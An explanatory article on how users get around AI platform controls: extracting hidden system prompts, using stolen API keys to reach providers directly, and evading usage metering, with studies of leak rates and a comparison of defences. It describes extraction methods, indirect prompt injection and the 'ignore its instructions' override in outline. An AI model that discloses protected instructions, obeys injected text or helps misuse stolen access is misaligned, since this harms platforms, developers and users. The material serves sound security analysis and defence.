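# Circumvention of AI platform controls: system-prompt extraction, direct provider access and metering manipulation

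## How an AI platform passes requests to a model, and where its controls sit

Many AI apps, such as tutoring services and shops' support chatbots, usually send what their users type to a model that another company runs, and pass the answer back. The company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the model provider. The app between the user and the provider is the platform. It adds instructions that turn a general model into a tutor or a shop assistant, and it sets limits and a price.

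Circumvention means using the model while escaping some of what the platform added. Some users read the platform's hidden instructions, some send requests directly to the provider, and some stay on the platform but use more than their plan allows. How much each method achieves depends on where the controls sit, which is easiest to see by following one request.

### One request and its reply

An app that helps fourteen-year-olds with algebra might allow twenty questions a day on its free plan. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, describes a similar tutor that is instructed to give hints and withhold the full solution.

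When a student types a question about the sides of a rectangular garden, the phone sends it to the app's server with a credential showing that the student has logged in. The app may reject an overlong question before sending it, but a check on the phone offers little protection because the student owns the phone and can change what it sends. For the same reason, the phone should never hold the API key, the secret string that identifies the platform's paying account to the provider's programming interface. OpenAI warns in *Best practices for API key safety* that anyone who takes a key from a browser or mobile app can make requests on its owner's behalf and run up charges.

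The app's server is the first machine in the chain that the platform controls. It confirms the login, looks up the student's plan and counts the question against the day's allowance. It may also run the text through a filter. Then it puts the system prompt before the student's question. This prompt, which the student normally never sees, instructs the model to act as an algebra tutor and give hints without handing over the solution. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likens the system prompt to the core program logic of ordinary software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that executes it. The server should also attach an identifier for the student. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address for this, which turns it into a fixed string that does not itself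 identify the person.

The request next reaches the gateway, a server that holds the provider credentials, routes requests and records usage. A small platform may run it on the same machine as the app, and a larger one may rent it from a specialist company. *OpenAI API Security*, from the security vendor Reco, lists the gateway's functions as authentication, quotas, request inspection and logging. In the tutoring app, the gateway adds the API key. It also affects how much the provider can tell about the student. OpenRouter, which sells gateway access to many models, includes the platform's identifier for each user in a hashed identity that it sends to the provider. If the platform supplies no identifier, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect them all. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* documents a field for the same purpose in Vercel's own gateway.

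The provider checks the key first. If the platform has asked for it, the provider also rejects requests from unfamiliar network addresses, even when the key is valid. It compares the account's use with its rate limits, which are ceilings on requests or tokens in a period of time. (A token is the piece of text, often part of a word, in which models read, write and are billed.)

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company has sorted requests by level of risk since it introduced GPT-5. It may hold back a reply to a suspicious user while it runs further tests. In a high-confidence case it blocks that user's identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high-risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, then loses access to the model, usually after seven days. The criteria change over time, and the user-level blocks currently concern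 risky biology and chemistry.

All the text then reaches the model together. OpenAI trains its models to rank it by source, with OpenAI's own fixed rules first, then any messages OpenAI inserts, then the platform's instructions, then the user's, and last a set of defaults about matters such as style. Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. So when the student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the model should keep giving hints.

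The model may not follow the ranking of instructions, because nothing outside the model enforces it. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor's guide to a well-known list of security risks, contrasts this with a database, which can tell a command from a value. A model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully behave as the Spec intends, partly because training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use.

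The reply travels back along the same path. The provider counts the tokens that the model read and wrote and charges the platform's account. The gateway records the same usage under the student's account. The server may check the reply for problems, such as a full solution that slipped through, before the student sees it. Counting each account's usage to bill or limit it is called metering. The provider bills by its own count, so if the student evades the platform's metering, the platform still pays for the extra usage.

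### What the provider controls and what the platform controls

The provider's trained refusals, content classifiers and account monitoring apply to any request with a valid key, whichever app or person sent it. The platform's system prompt, filters and plan limits apply only to traffic that passes through the platform. In the table, "works" means that the control still operates, though it may not catch anything.

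| Control | User reads the system prompt | User reaches the provider without the platform | User defeats the platform's meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and classifiers (provider) | Works | Works | Works |
| Account monitoring (provider) | Works | Works, but watches the owner of the key | Works, but sees less if the user spreads requests over many accounts |
| System prompt (platform) | Works, with its wording exposed | Gone | Works |
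| Filters (platform) | Works | Gone | Works |
| Plan limits and price (platform) | Works | Gone | Gone |

The middle column is the worst for the platform, which loses control of the instructions as well as money. OpenAI lets whoever calls its interface write any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages. A person who calls it directly can therefore delete or replace the tutoring rules that used to outrank their own messages. OpenAI's fixed rules still apply, because neither developers nor users can override them.

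When a user reaches the provider directly, the platform's information about that user is also lost. The operator of a tutoring app knows that its students are fourteen and can filter accordingly. OpenAI's Spec acknowledges that a model reached through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, so the provider is poorly placed to make up for a child-safety filter that the user has bypassed. Monitoring is similarly weak when the key is stolen, because the conduct it flags appears under the victim's name.

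Reading the system prompt seems less serious by comparison, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, supports that view from a security standpoint. It holds in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. If a leak does damage, the fault is that someone stored a password in the prompt or let the model decide who may do what. OWASP (2026) kept this position when it revised its list in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the entry now covers all "hidden context", including descriptions of the tools a model can call, and developers should assume that outsiders can discover it.

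The advice is sound, but it does not remove the commercial risk for platforms that consist of little more than a good prompt. Yang and colleagues extracted hidden prompts from most of the 1,200 apps they tested, and every leaked prompt contained enough of the task rules to rebuild or clone the app. In 1.6 per cent of cases the prompt also contained access secrets such as keys. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt, so anyone who read it could have used that service at the developer's expense.

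### Extraction, prompt injection and jailbreaking

Writers on AI security often run these terms together. They name different failures, and different companies have to repair them.

System-prompt extraction is the recovery of hidden instructions from a model's replies, word for word or in substance. A student could extract the tutor's teaching rules by coaxing it into reciting them, or work them out by noting which questions it deflects. OWASP thinks attackers will almost always be able to work out a good deal of the instructions by using the application and watching the results.

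Prompt injection is input text that makes a model follow instructions other than those its operator gave. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary, but a postscript in the article tells the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The user is the intended victim. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary and ask about the postscript. This injection is indirect because the instruction arrives in someone else's document. The student's order to the tutor to drop its hints-only rule is a direct injection.

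A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce content its provider trained or instructed it to refuse. Getting the tutor to explain how to build a weapon would be a jailbreak, but getting it to solve the student's algebra problem would not, because only the app's rules forbid that.

Other sources use the term "prompt injection" more loosely. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies it to any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which covers nearly everything above. OWASP also classes jailbreaking as a form of injection, in a passage that appears in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025). According to SC Media, OWASP tied injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 it had broadened the idea and separated the direct and indirect forms.

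The narrower senses are more useful for working out who must act. A jailbreak gets past the provider's training, so the provider has to fix it. If a student persuades the tutor to give more than hints, the platform has to act, because the instruction was its own. Extracting a system prompt doesn't in itself break any content rule, but it can help with the other attacks. In 0.8 per cent of the leaks that Yang and colleagues examined, the prompt contained the underlying model's rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, and an attacker who has read those rules can write prompts that avoid them.

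### Who does this, and why

A fair amount of extraction is done out of curiosity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss, while exploring Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, got it to reproduce a long document about its values. The text came from the model's training, not its system prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell soon confirmed that it was real, and the company published the full version in January 2026. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, so not every company chooses to keep them secret.

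Competitors have a more commercial motive, since a rival's prompt is finished product design that they can copy. Security researchers use much the same techniques, then report what they find. Yang and colleagues disclosed their results to all six companies whose app stores they tested. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four acknowledged the reports without assigning a formal severity rating.

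People who bypass the platform or its meter mostly want the model itself. Some live where the provider does not sell, and others want a lower price. The crudest way to get one is to make a company's support chatbot do unrelated work, such as writing code, for free. Google's threat researchers describe this as low-level theft in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million*. The criminals they tracked in 2026 instead targeted exposed model servers and working API keys. Running models this way at a victim's expense is called LLMjacking. One group steals the access and another resells it by subscription, well below the legitimate price. Some subscribers may not know or ask why the price is so low.

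### Why a price or a quota can also protect

Plan limits exist mainly to cover costs, and a student who gets a few algebra questions past the limit endangers nobody. But the limits also provide some safety, because attacks on models partly depend on repetition. Models can answer the same query differently each time, which is why Yang and colleagues sent each test query ten times. Their threat model also assumes an attacker who can send unlimited queries, which a quota prevents.

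A cap on requests lowers the chance that one of them succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, twenty attempts give about an 18 per cent chance and five hundred give about 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. An abuser learns from refusals, so the odds may climb faster than this, but resending a request that the model reliably refuses doesn't help. A cap also can't stop an attempt that works first time. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* recommends rate limits against extraction because slower probing gives defenders a chance to notice it. OWASP's 2026 list also advises a quota on requests from any one source in a given period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

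The other benefit is that paying ties use to an account. OpenAI suggests that platforms require a login, and says that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces risk further. If each request comes from a stable account, a provider can block one abuser without affecting the platform's other users. But OpenAI also says that such blocks work only if the platform stops the blocked person from opening a new account. Free accounts that take a minute to create offer little protection against this. Account pooling, which spreads one party's use over many accounts so that each looks ordinary, defeats both the quota and the block.

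## How system prompts leak, and how often

A quota slows down a student who wants to read the algebra tutor's instructions, but it doesn't stop them. The platform sends those instructions, called the system prompt, to the model with every question, because without them the model wouldn't act as a tutor. Anyone who can get the model to repeat its input can get the prompt.

### Why a model can repeat its instructions

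A language model writes its reply one token at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. In a chat app, that text is a single sequence containing the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved documents. Markers show which parts come from the system and which from the user. These markers are also tokens, and the model has to learn what they mean during training.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) calls these role labels conventions. It credits Wallace and colleagues (2024) with showing that training a model to rank instructions makes it more robust, but says the ranking is still "not an architectural guarantee".

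Ordinary software can check a password without revealing it, because its code determines exactly what it sends out. But a language model can follow the rules in a system prompt only if they are in its input, and anything in its input can appear in its reply. Telling the model to keep the prompt confidential doesn't guarantee secrecy, because the model weighs that instruction against the user's request.

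Many platforms never tell the model to keep its instructions private, so a model that recites them on request isn't disobeying anyone.

Clearer markers between the system prompt and the user message did not prevent extraction in early tests. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tried to recover known prompts from eleven models, some of which marked this boundary. They counted a prompt as approximately extracted if the attempt recovered at least 90 per cent of its tokens in the right order. By that measure, they extracted 86.0 per cent of the prompts from GPT-4 and 95.2 per cent from the largest Llama-2 chat model, both of which had marked boundaries. All eleven models are long out of date, so these rates do not describe current models, but current models still read all their input as one sequence.

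### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues, whose June 2026 study of 1,200 apps supplies the main figures on leakage, also examined what happens inside a model when a protective instruction fails. They looked at attention, the step that sets how much each earlier token counts as the model writes the next one. In successful attacks, attention shifted away from the protective instruction and towards the user's query, so the instruction had less and less influence on the reply. They named this attention drift.

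To measure it, they divided the average attention on the protective instruction by the sum of that figure and the average attention on the extraction query:

ratio = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(query))

At a ratio of 0.5, the two passages count equally, and near zero the model almost ignores the instruction. The test combined 10 system prompts, 100 protective instructions and 200 extraction queries, for 200,000 cases on each of three small open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. On all three, the ratio tended to be lower when the prompt leaked than when the model refused, and the difference appeared as early as the first token of the reply.

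They then traced where the gap comes from. The model gives each earlier token a score for how well it matches what the model is about to write. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Before the scoring, the instruction and the query looked almost alike. The query's tokens then scored slightly higher, which makes sense, since the model is composing an answer to the query. Softmax exaggerated the difference. Yang and colleagues approximate the result as

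P(query) / P(instruction) ≈ e^(μq − μi) × (nq ρq) / (ni ρi)

Here P is a passage's total share of attention, n its length in tokens, ρ the fraction of its tokens with a score of zero or more, and μ the average of those scores. The letters q and i stand for the query and the instruction.

The reported averages produce a fairly mild effect in this formula. For Llama-2, μ is 0.335 for the query and 0.242 for the instruction, and ρ is 1.537 per cent against 1.388 per cent. If the passages are equally long, the query gets about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction. The ratio is similar for Llama-3.1 and about 1.6 for Mistral. The true gap may be wider, because an average can hide a few very high scores, which softmax would favour most. But the formula and the averages don't by themselves explain why a protective instruction would receive almost no attention, as in the example of a successful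 attack on Llama-2.

Whether drift causes leaks is harder to settle. Yang and colleagues mostly write that drift is "associated" with leakage or "correlates" with it, which is the right wording for these measurements. Causation could run the other way, since a model that is going to refuse may attend to the protective instruction because it contains the wording of a refusal. The ratio also leaves out the rest of the system prompt, which is the text a leaking model copies.

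They come closest to a causal test with the defence they built, which places a short string of trained artificial tokens after the protective instruction. Part of the training rewards the model for attending to that instruction. When they removed this part on Llama-3.1, protection got worse, and the model sometimes refused at first and then complied later in the same reply. Untrained random tokens in the same place did almost nothing. So raising attention to the instruction does seem to reduce leaks. But protection fell slightly more when they removed a different part of the training, which taught the model to produce a set refusal phrase. Attention drift therefore looks like one contributing cause, but the evidence comes from small models, and the ablation covers only one of them.

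### How the text gets out

In the most familiar kind of leak, the model states its instructions, either in a single reply or, as *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes, over several. A platform that checks replies only for the prompt's exact wording will miss a good paraphrase. Requests for the prompt can also look innocent. Yang and colleagues point out that many contain no order to override anything, which is one reason filters built to catch prompt injection let many of them through.

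An observer can also work out the instructions from the product's behaviour. A rival who gives the algebra tutor a few hundred problems could learn when it offers a second hint and how it responds to a wrong answer, then write a prompt that does the same. Yang and colleagues call this prompt stealing and treat it mainly as a way to imitate a product. It can't reveal a password or a developer's phone number that never affects a reply. It is very hard to block because the app is meant to give each of the answers collected.

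A service's replies can also reveal which model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 test services, ten on each of six models. Starting from a guess at each hidden prompt, they compared each service's replies with those of the six candidate models and identified the right one 71.7 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time.

In the third route, the company publishes the text by accident, so nobody has to extract it by talking to the model. This happened to Meta's WhatsApp in October 2026. Redact, a firm that sells data-deletion tools, noticed that WhatsApp's help pages contained text that browsers did not display. According to the firm's own account, *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026), Redact read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. *WhatsApp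 help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blocks sat near a page element called HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude, in which "LLM" stands for large language model.

Two of the blocks drew most of the attention. One dealt with people who can't delete their account because they have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp instructed the chatbot to explain that deletion would follow automatically, 30 days after deactivation or 120 days without use (365 in the United States), and not to recommend contacting any data protection authority. WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe states that users may complain to one. The other applied when a user mentioned lawyers or legal action, and barred the chatbot from referring to privacy laws even if the user had brought them up.

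Most of the rest was harmless. TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* notes that some of the rules protected users, such as one against suggesting that a minor give a false age. The article also points out that Redact found rules for the chatbot but no record of what it told anyone.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them on the public pages. Both of the contentious notes were still there on the evening of 15 October, and all 102 blocks were gone by the early hours of the 18th. A spokesman did not say how long the text had been public or whether other companies' chatbots had read it, according to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026). Any AI assistant that fetched one of those pages for a user could have read WhatsApp's instructions along with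 the help text. If it followed them, that would have been an unintended indirect prompt injection.

This leak did not involve the model, so better training could not have prevented it. The notes were also attached to help pages, and a company that guards only its main system prompt may overlook instructions stored there. Distributed software carries a similar risk because customers can open the files on their own machines. Anthropic had a leak of this kind in 2026 because of a packaging error in Claude Code, its programming assistant. A platform that assembles its prompt on the user's phone delivers the text to everyone who installs the app, even without such an error.

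### What 1,200 apps gave up

Yang and colleagues measured the first of these routes, in which the model itself discloses the prompt. They considered popularity, function and category in choosing 200 apps from each of six platforms where developers publish AI apps: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They collected extraction queries from open security communities and sent each one to every app ten times.

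The researchers accepted a leak as real if the developer confirmed that the text was the app's prompt. If they couldn't reach the developer, at least seven of the ten replies had to agree in substance, and two researchers working separately had to judge the leak genuine.

By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 apps leaked, or 88.7 per cent. The six platforms' rates, which the study does not match to platform names, were 81.0 (162 of 200 apps), 85.0, 89.0, 90.5, 93.0 and 93.5 per cent.

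Apart from the app's task rules, few of the leaked prompts contained anything that would worry a security team. The shares in the table come from Yang and colleagues, and the approximate counts are those shares multiplied by the 1,064 apps that leaked their prompts.

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking apps | Approximate number of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Task rules and operating logic | 100% | 1,064 |
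| Workflow details, such as how the app calls its tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data, including phone numbers and home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| The underlying model's rules against jailbreaks and injection | 0.8% | 9 |

Workflow details are more worrying than their share suggests, because they show an attacker what the app can do besides generate text. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, an AI programming app, that let an attacker use the leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. The underlying fault was the tool's weak protection, but the prompt helped the attacker find it.

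The researchers wrote directly to 368 developers, and many of those who replied had expected their prompts to stay private. Some then removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys.

About 52 per cent of the leaking apps in the study had an instruction in the prompt not to reveal it, and Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. But they could only count the instruction in prompts they had managed to read. Nobody knows how many of the 136 apps that didn't leak also had one, so the 52 per cent figure alone doesn't show how well the instruction works.

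The published figure of 52 per cent can't show how much a protective instruction helps, because it covers only the 1,064 apps that leaked. About 553 of those had an instruction. If all 136 apps that didn't leak also had one, then 80 per cent of the apps with an instruction leaked, against every app without one, so the instruction helped. If none of the 136 had one, then every app with an instruction leaked, against 79 per cent of those without, so it did no good. The published figure fits both cases and everything in between. In all of them, at least four in five apps with an instruction leaked. Measuring the benefit requires testing the same prompt with and without the instruction, as the same team later did in its laboratory tests of defences.

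The overall rate fits earlier work. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) tested more than 200 of the customised chatbots in OpenAI's store soon after they appeared and found a significant weakness to extraction. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) covered 14,904 of them and found 92.2 per cent vulnerable, according to Serpa and colleagues. Both studies looked at OpenAI's store, and the newer study from Yang and colleagues suggests the problem is about as bad in other companies' stores.

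### Newer models do better

The app studies can't separate the model's weakness from the developer's carelessness. Serpa and colleagues came closer to doing so by giving every model the same task. They tested the 363 text models that the gateway company OpenRouter listed on 6 October 2026. Each model got a short system prompt containing a random 16-character code and a firm order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to extract the code through ordinary chat. Only an exact copy of the code counted as a success.

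Of the 363 models, 296 revealed the code and 50 did not. The other 17 could not be used in the test, so the failure rate among the rest was about 86 per cent. This is very close to the app figure, but it measures something different. A model counted as failing if it revealed the code in even one conversation.

The 50 models that resisted extraction include all the GPT-6 models in the catalogue and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. About half of the 50 are OpenAI's. After extracting codes from the easier models, the researchers ran about 2,700 more conversations, mostly against the remaining ones, and got only one more code, so luck alone doesn't explain the resistance. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be slightly easier to extract prompts from, perhaps because they were better at following any instruction, including a malicious one. Training models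 to rank instructions by priority seems to have changed that at the top of the market, although progress has been uneven. The researchers failed to extract GPT-5's code but got the codes of the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Serpa and colleagues set out the limits of their test. A model that kept the code has only been shown to withstand the methods they tried. A model that revealed it followed a user's request over the system prompt's instruction at least once, but it might still protect a credit-card number, because a secret with an obvious meaning may trigger other safeguards. The catalogue also counts each model once, however many people use it, so the 86 per cent figure is a share of models, not of use.

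A platform that moves its apps to a model more resistant to extraction will probably leak less, but how much less is uncertain. A random 16-character code is much smaller to protect than a long prompt that shapes every answer, and users can't infer it from ordinary conversation the way they can infer a tutor's rules from its hints.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Serpa and colleagues could check each success at once because they had written the secret themselves. Someone who extracts an unknown prompt can judge only from the model's output. Models can easily generate convincing prompts, so a reply that looks exactly like a set of hidden instructions may be partly or wholly made up. For example, the algebra tutor might correctly repeat its instruction to give hints, then add that it must be encouraging and never do homework for students. Those rules are plausible for any tutor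 but may not be in this one's prompt.

Repeating the question is a weaker check than it looks, because ten replies from the same model are not independent evidence. If the model fills gaps with whatever a tutor's prompt usually contains, it will tend to fill them the same way each time, so its replies can easily agree in substance. The rule Yang and colleagues used, seven consistent replies in ten, therefore screens out random invention better than invention that the model repeats. Their two reviewers had the same difficulty because they had no original prompt to compare with.

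It is hard to say how much this inflates the 88.7 per cent. The researchers contacted 368 developers directly, and not all replied, so developers probably confirmed no more than about a third of the leaks. Some contents are themselves good evidence that a leak is real. A model is very unlikely to invent a working API key, for example, and the developer of the travel planner cancelled the one the researchers found. But every leaked prompt contained generic task rules, which are the easiest contents for a model to make up. The figure is best taken as strong evidence that most such apps leak and weaker evidence of the exact share.

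Zhang and colleagues had a better method in one respect, because they began with prompts they already knew. They made 16,000 extraction attempts and trained a small model to estimate how much of the true prompt each had recovered, based on how well its output agreed with the outputs of differently worded queries. Different queries are less likely to agree by accident than repeats of the same query, and the researchers could use the known prompts to check how far to trust that agreement. When the method's confidence was at least 90 per cent, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time for most of the models they examined, and about 80 per cent of the time for Alpaca-7B, a small model.

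Those odds may not carry over to today's products. The prompts in the experiment were mostly short, and in one of the three collections the researchers dropped any conversation longer than 256 tokens. Commercial chatbots now have system prompts many times that length, and a method that reliably recognises an accurate copy of a short prompt may do worse with a long copy that is mostly accurate but contains some false passages.

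Researchers can check text extracted from real products against system prompts that companies have published. Anthropic published a version of Claude 3's system prompt in March 2024, and Zhang and colleagues compared their extracted text with it in a later revision of their paper. The extracted version carried the date 13 March, while the published one was from 4 March. Parts of a prompt change from day to day, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model made up the text. If a method accurately recovers a published prompt, researchers have some reason to trust it on an unpublished prompt from a similar model.

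Text that leaks by accident is usually easier to authenticate. Redact copied WhatsApp's notes directly from the pages, the Internet Archive holds copies of the pages from before and after the notes were removed, and WhatsApp confirmed what the notes were.

### What leaked prompts have shown the public

People have wanted to read system prompts almost since chatbots became popular. In April 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that David An, a mathematics student at the University of Illinois, had got Snapchat's My AI to reveal the instructions Snap had given OpenAI's model. They touched on what the chatbot knew about users' location, which users cared about. Public collections on GitHub, the code-sharing site, have since gathered the prompts of more than thirty AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit. Serpa and colleagues put the collections' stars, GitHub's form of bookmark,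 at more than 137,000.

The subject reached general newspapers in May 2026, when the Washington Post published Kevin Schaul's *See the hidden rules behind AI*. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, summarised the article because one of its researchers, Anna Neumann, had contributed to it. In.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), a Greek report that draws on the Post's coverage, describes the system prompts collected by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, who calls himself a random guy from Iceland whose hobby is playing with AI. Johnson persuaded the most popular chatbots to disclose their prompts, which run from 2,300 to 27,000 words each.

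Most of the rules concern the chatbot's personality or company policy, and many are dull. Claude must never reproduce song lyrics. ChatGPT must avoid some stock phrases, including "If you want". OpenAI's programming tool Codex must not mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI apparently added that rule after users noticed that ChatGPT mentioned goblins oddly often.

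The goblin rule shows why companies rely on prompts. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, whereas a new sentence in the prompt takes effect at once. Companies also edit prompts to address more serious problems. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced a stream of antisemitic posts in July 2025, the company deleted an instruction that had encouraged it to offend people who are politically correct. When critics complained that Grok leaned on the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, the company added a rule against doing so when Grok is asked for its own view on a contested political question.

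These examples illustrate how system prompts take precedence over what the user types, as Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) note in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, a study of what users think of the prompts. Johnson says in the Greek report that you sometimes realise the model isn't being honest with you because someone has told it to behave that way. Someone who knows the rule about legal questions in WhatsApp's notes can at least interpret the chatbot's silence on privacy law. To anyone else, the chatbot seems to have nothing to say, which is one argument for publishing prompts.

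The texts in Johnson's collection are also hard to verify. The Greek report does not mention any company confirming them, and a model reproducing a 27,000-word document has many chances to add a rule of its own. A leaked rule also shows only what a company asked its model to do. WhatsApp's support chatbot may sometimes have mentioned a regulator despite its instructions, just as thousands of apps have recited instructions they were told not to reveal.

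## Defences against system-prompt extraction

A platform can try to keep its prompt private by adding protective text to it, checking replies before users see them, giving the model the instructions in a different form, or watching for users who repeatedly try to extract them. The choice depends largely on who runs the model. A tutoring app that rents a model through a provider's interface controls its own prompt and can inspect the replies, but it can't access the model's internals. The provider can, and so can a platform that runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on its own machines.

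Defences also affect honest users, who may get worse answers or be blocked. Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to measure both protection and these side effects. The benchmark has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 extraction queries for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions suited to the prompts. They ran it on the three small open models whose attention they had studied. They used GPT-4.1 to score each reply to an attack from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it revealed. GPT-4.1 also scored the answers to ordinary questions for quality and for how closely they matched what the model wrote without any defence.

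The table covers the seven existing defences compared in the paper, a plain protective instruction, and AREA, the paper's own defence. Each figure averages the published scores across the models, and the usability column also averages the two scores for ordinary answers.

| Defence | What it does | Leakage (lower is better) | Usability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Tells the model not to disclose its prompt | 5.5 | 7.1 |
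| Random insertion | Scatters irrelevant tokens around the prompt | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Repeated prefix | Puts a long, meaningless repetition before the prompt | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Fake prompt | Adds a decoy for attackers to find | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Local lookup only | Limits the length of any sentence the model may quote | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests each reply and regenerates suspicious ones | 3.7 | 4.9 |
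| Prompt obfuscation (two models only) | Replaces the prompt's text with learned vectors | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| SysVec | Replaces the text with vectors added deeper in the model | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| AREA | Keeps the text and adds a few learned vectors | 1.7 | 6.6 |

### Instructions that forbid disclosure

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal it. In LeakBench, this barely affected ordinary answers but still let much of the prompt leak. The four wording-based defences in the table did no better. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the defences being old, since researchers designed them to stop blunt requests and attackers have since changed their methods.

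How much a defensive instruction helps depends on the model. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) tested one on five models. The instruction cut the share of prompts recovered from GPT-4 from as much as 99 per cent to zero, but Google's Gemma-2 still leaked about 65 to 75 per cent. These figures need some caution because, for each model and set of prompts, the published rate with the instruction is identical to the last decimal place for all three kinds of attack, which would be a strange coincidence in separate measurements. The study also counted an attack as successful only when the reply closely matched the meaning of the whole prompt, so a reply that revealed half of a tutor's rules would probably have counted as a failure.

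*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) used a judge that accepted paraphrases and found a smaller benefit. Across 59 attack queries from a public benchmark, a fixed instruction lowered the average success rate from 42 to 28 per cent on GPT-5-mini and from 59 to 51 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time and measured extraction quality, the similarity between the extracted and true prompts. A simple instruction cut extraction quality by 6.0 per cent, and a detailed one describing known attacks cut it by 18.4 per cent.

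Better wording can help more than that. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to rewrite loose confidentiality statements as explicit rules. The rules forbade disclosing any part of the protected text, told the model to refuse requests to transform it, and took priority over the user's formatting requests. The researchers then tried requests that disguised disclosure as routine formatting, using only system prompts that the models had protected when asked outright. On Gemini-2.5-flash, the share of system prompts leaked in response to requests for structured formats fell from 74 to 11 per cent. On the open-weight Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 96 to 76 per cent.

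Jawad and Brunel automated the search for good wording. Their program appends a short protective text, which they call a shield, to the end of the system prompt. A language model proposes five shields, and the program tries each one against 50 attack queries and a set of ordinary questions. The language model then sees the best shields so far with their scores and writes five more. The program looks for the shield with the lowest value of

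score = L + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − U)

L measures leakage. For each attack, the program finds the longest sequence of the prompt's tokens that appears in the same order in the reply and divides its length by the length of the prompt. It then combines the results so that the worst leaks count most. U measures usefulness by comparing shielded and unshielded answers with a set of reference answers. U equals 1 when both are equally close to the references. A shield that lowers U to 0.8 adds 10 to the score, far more than any leak can add, so the search discards it.

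This method needs only ordinary access to the model. On the benchmark of 59 queries, which were not used in the search, the average attack success rate fell to 8 per cent on GPT-5-mini, 5 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini and 4 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. Usefulness, measured by similarity to a reference answer, stayed at or above 99.7 per cent of its original level, although this is a crude test that could miss a single broken rule.

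The success rates are also averages over single queries. If each query had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 59 independent queries would succeed about 95 per cent of the time, so a low average doesn't show that a prompt would stay secret from someone who tries every query on the list.

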